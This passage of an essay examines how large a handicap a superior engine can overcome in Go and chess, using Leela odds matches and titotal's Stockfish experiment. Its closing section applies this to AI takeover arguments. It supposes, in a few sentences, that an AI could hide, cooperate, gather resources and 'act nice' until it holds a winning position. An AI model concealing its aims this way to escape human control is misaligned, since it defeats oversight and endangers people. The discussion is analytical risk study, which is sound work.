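The perfect player can overcome a handicap of about 25 points. The opponent-aware player loses 8 points on risky moves but makes its opponent lose 20 more points through mistakes, so it can overcome 37. The reckless player causes even more mistakes but loses too many points doing so.

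An opponent-aware player can copy the perfect player whenever tricks wouldn't help, so the best possible opponent could overcome a handicap at least as large as the headroom in points, meaning what a human loses against a perfect player. The limit is the largest number of points that any opponent could make the human lose, net of the points the opponent gives up to do it. Nobody has measured this limit for Shin or any other player.

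A trailing player can also sometimes win more often by taking risks that lower their average gain. If White faces a 19-point handicap and gains a net 15 points in every game by playing steadily, White always loses. A riskier style that gains 5 points in 60% of games and 25 points in the other 40% averages only 13 points, but it wins 40% of the time.

The human can give up a few points to keep the game simple, as Shin did in the third game of his match.

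Some evidence suggests that professionals' mistakes depend on the kind of position. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on each other by repeatedly adding a stone at a random empty point and recording how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulated, while those of programs from computer tournaments seemed to stay low. Tiredness and time pressure also build up during that part of the game, so complexity may not explain the whole rise.

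KataGo's handicap setting is meant to exploit this difference. Its main developer described the training in a comment on titotal's LessWrong post *When do brains beat brawn in chess* (2023). The stronger copy gets up to eight times as many playouts, and the weaker one learns to prefer simple positions. Both use the same neural network, so a trick that works too well soon stops working, and KataGo learns general ways to make a game difficult rather than one opponent's weaknesses. In Vargo's tests, each doubling of playouts was worth 0.3 stones, so eight times the playouts is worth about one stone, which is less than the handicaps that programs give professionals.

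A program that considers only its chance of winning also struggles to recognize moves that lose points when it starts far behind. In the model of Morandin and colleagues with β = 0.5, each point changes the odds of winning by a factor of about 1.65. In a level game, losing 2 points cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 27%. For a player who is 19 points behind, the same loss cuts it from 0.0075% to 0.0028%, a difference too small for a program to detect reliably. Morandin and colleagues addressed this by evaluating moves as if the trailing player had bonus points that made the game closer. On a 9×9 board, their program beat a professional-level player despite a penalty of six extra points.

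### The limit in chess

Chess has only three results, so mistakes count in half points. If a lost position is worth 0 to the stronger side, a drawn one ½ and a won one 1, then

stronger side's result = starting value + human's errors − stronger side's errors

At queen odds, where the stronger side starts without its queen, the starting value is almost certainly 0, a loss for the stronger side if both sides play perfectly. Even a perfect player could not draw or win unless the human made a move that gave up the win.

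This calculation treats a missing knight and a missing queen as the same handicap, since both positions are presumably lost. In practice, a bigger material lead lets the human make more small mistakes and still win. A missing knight is worth about 3 pawns, a rook 4 and a queen 8, according to Leela Chess Zero's estimates. If a win requires a lead of about one pawn, the human's mistakes can add up to about 2 pawns at knight odds and 7 at queen odds before the game becomes a draw. These values come from experience and have no exact meaning under perfect play.

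A handicap also offsets more rating points when the human is stronger. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs Leela's odds programs, estimates that a knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is near international master level. It was worth about 600 between Kaufman and the students he taught, and perhaps 50 between average eight-year-olds, according to remarks that titotal quotes. Young children give away pieces so often that one extra knight hardly matters.

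Every move in a lost position is equally correct, so perfect play doesn't help the stronger side provoke the error it needs. Choosing the moves that delay the loss longest can make that error less likely. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* complained that Stockfish is a poor partner for practising won endgames because its king often runs away to delay checkmate, and then isn't there to help the defence.

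In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman describes a knight-odds game in which Leela had to choose between giving up a rook and allowing a checkmate by sacrifice. He argues that allowing the checkmate was better, because any grandmaster would win with an extra rook but might miss the sacrifice without a hint that it was there.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested how much such choices matter. When Leela searches normally, it concentrates more and more on the opponent's best replies. Joshi's method stops this after a small number of simulated continuations. From then on, the simulated opponent keeps choosing among its replies in the same proportions, even if deeper search shows that some of them are bad. Leela still searches its own moves in full. Both methods played at queen odds against the same opponent:

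| Positions searched per move | Wins with normal search | Wins with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With normal search, Leela became worse at giving odds when it searched 20,000 positions instead of 800, because its play became more like that of an engine built for ordinary chess. When the simulated opponent was kept fallible, extra search helped at every step. This is the clearest evidence that getting closer to perfect play can reduce the handicap a player can overcome.

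In March 2026, Leela's developers offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat one of their programs over 30 blitz games. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished with a winning score, 20 to 14. The international master Felix Xie had the next best result, losing 25 to 32.

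Leela often aimed for closed positions where the human had to give back material to make progress. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, which is a long time to avoid serious mistakes in blitz. Players often failed to win endgames when they were only about a piece ahead. Leela also avoids trading pieces. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent.

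The result depends heavily on how long the human has to think. At rook odds in blitz, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. In the Jerusalem tournament, the human players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed. Its performance rating at rook odds there was 2321, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, almost 600 points lower. The humans still won only five of the 31 rook-odds games. Every human winner scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

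### What handicaps imply about AI risk

Some people who worry about advanced AI compare humanity with a chess amateur facing a grandmaster. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has argued that the details of such a fight hardly matter, because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with a large enough head start, and played Stockfish at various odds to find out how large the head start must be.

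titotal estimated an official-scale rating of about 1100 for themselves and 3549 for Stockfish 14. On those ratings, an even game would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Knight | Lost every game |
| Rook | Won about 2%, after roughly 20 games without even a draw |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Queen | Won about 90% |

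At queen odds, titotal played safely and traded pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a side with all its pieces has 39 points of material, 30% more than the 30 points of a side without its queen. After all the knights and bishops are traded, the count is 27 to 18, a 50% advantage.

titotal concluded that there is always some disadvantage that no amount of intelligence can overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and computers, they might therefore win even though it was much smarter. titotal didn't claim to know how large an advantage people would need, and noted that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

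*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar argument using ratings. It puts AlphaZero at about 3500 and a pawn at about 200 rating points, so losing a queen should lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it easily.

A ceiling on skill would make this argument stronger, because it would cap the disadvantage that even a perfect opponent could offset. Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

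1. Even the best possible opponent can overcome only a limited disadvantage.
2. People already play well enough for that limit to be fairly low.
3. People would start the conflict with an advantage larger than the limit.
4. The conflict would be enough like a game for the same reasoning to apply.

The Go formula supports the idea of a limit, but titotal's experiment measured that limit with Stockfish, which is poorly suited to handicap games. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* objected that Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best reply. One compared it to an AI that won't send a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are as clever as it is and will see the danger. Another pointed out that Stockfish's developers hardly ever tune it for games that start with a piece missing.

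Later results proved these commenters right. *Queen for Knight challenge*, a forum thread about the Leela match, reports that players below FIDE Master level (normally a rating of 2300) generally can't win a blitz match against Leela even at full queen odds. That rating is about 800 points above the 1500 predicted for AlphaZero without its queen, though the gap would be smaller in slow games. After LeelaQueenOdds appeared, a reviewer returned to titotal's post and judged that the program had severely undermined the post's main result.

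Another reviewer couldn't tell whether Leela did better because it was trained at odds or because it played for mistakes. Joshi's test compared search methods, and the win rate at 20,000 positions rose from 25% to 82%, so playing for mistakes evidently matters a great deal. The newer programs can overcome larger handicaps, but even LeelaQueenOdds would lose to titotal if it gave up enough pieces.

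The main objection to a low limit on the handicap is that people may be much further from perfect play in the real world than in chess. One commenter compared human competence in real life to that of a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. But in tic-tac-toe, an ordinary adult can draw against any opponent, so extra intelligence is useless. Estimates of how far top chess or Go players are from perfect play can't show where real conflicts fall between these extremes.

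Another commenter replied that the real world is also much less predictable. A far more intelligent forecaster might be no better at predicting the weather on a particular day next year. In the Go formula, such luck would add another term to the final margin. It could help the side that starts behind or ruin a perfect plan. The side with better judgment would do better on average over many contests, but might not do better in a particular one.

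The most serious problem with the argument is that people may not get to fight while they are ahead. A chess program that starts without its queen has to play on from that position, but an AI in a weak position could cooperate, hide, make allies and gather resources, and start a conflict only once its disadvantage was small enough. Several commenters raised this point, and one expected any capable AI to "act nice" until it was in a winning position. titotal avoids the problem by assuming that people discover the AI early, so the argument depends on how likely that is. The argument also requires people to act together, whereas a chess player controls all the pieces.

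A conflict between an AI and people also differs from a game in speed. Chess players take turns, but a fast AI might act a thousand times before people acted once. In Go, one free move near the start is worth about 13 points, so two would more than cancel a two-stone handicap. The rules of a real conflict aren't fixed either, so each side might find moves that the other didn't know were possible, which can't happen in chess when both players know the rules. One commenter suggested, for example, that an attacker could wreck an economy with counterfeit money, and another answered that a government could restore people's balances from bank records and issue new notes.

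Critics of titotal's experiment said that an amateur's results against Stockfish show essentially nothing about the advantage people would need against an AI. They seem right that the results don't show how large that advantage would have to be. The experiment does refute the claim that a more intelligent player must win from any starting position, but most arguments for AI risk rely on much weaker claims.

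Some commenters wanted similar experiments in Go, where handicaps come in smaller steps. One of them thought KataGo on consumer hardware could give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. That estimate fits the fast games between programs and professionals better than it fits Shin's match.
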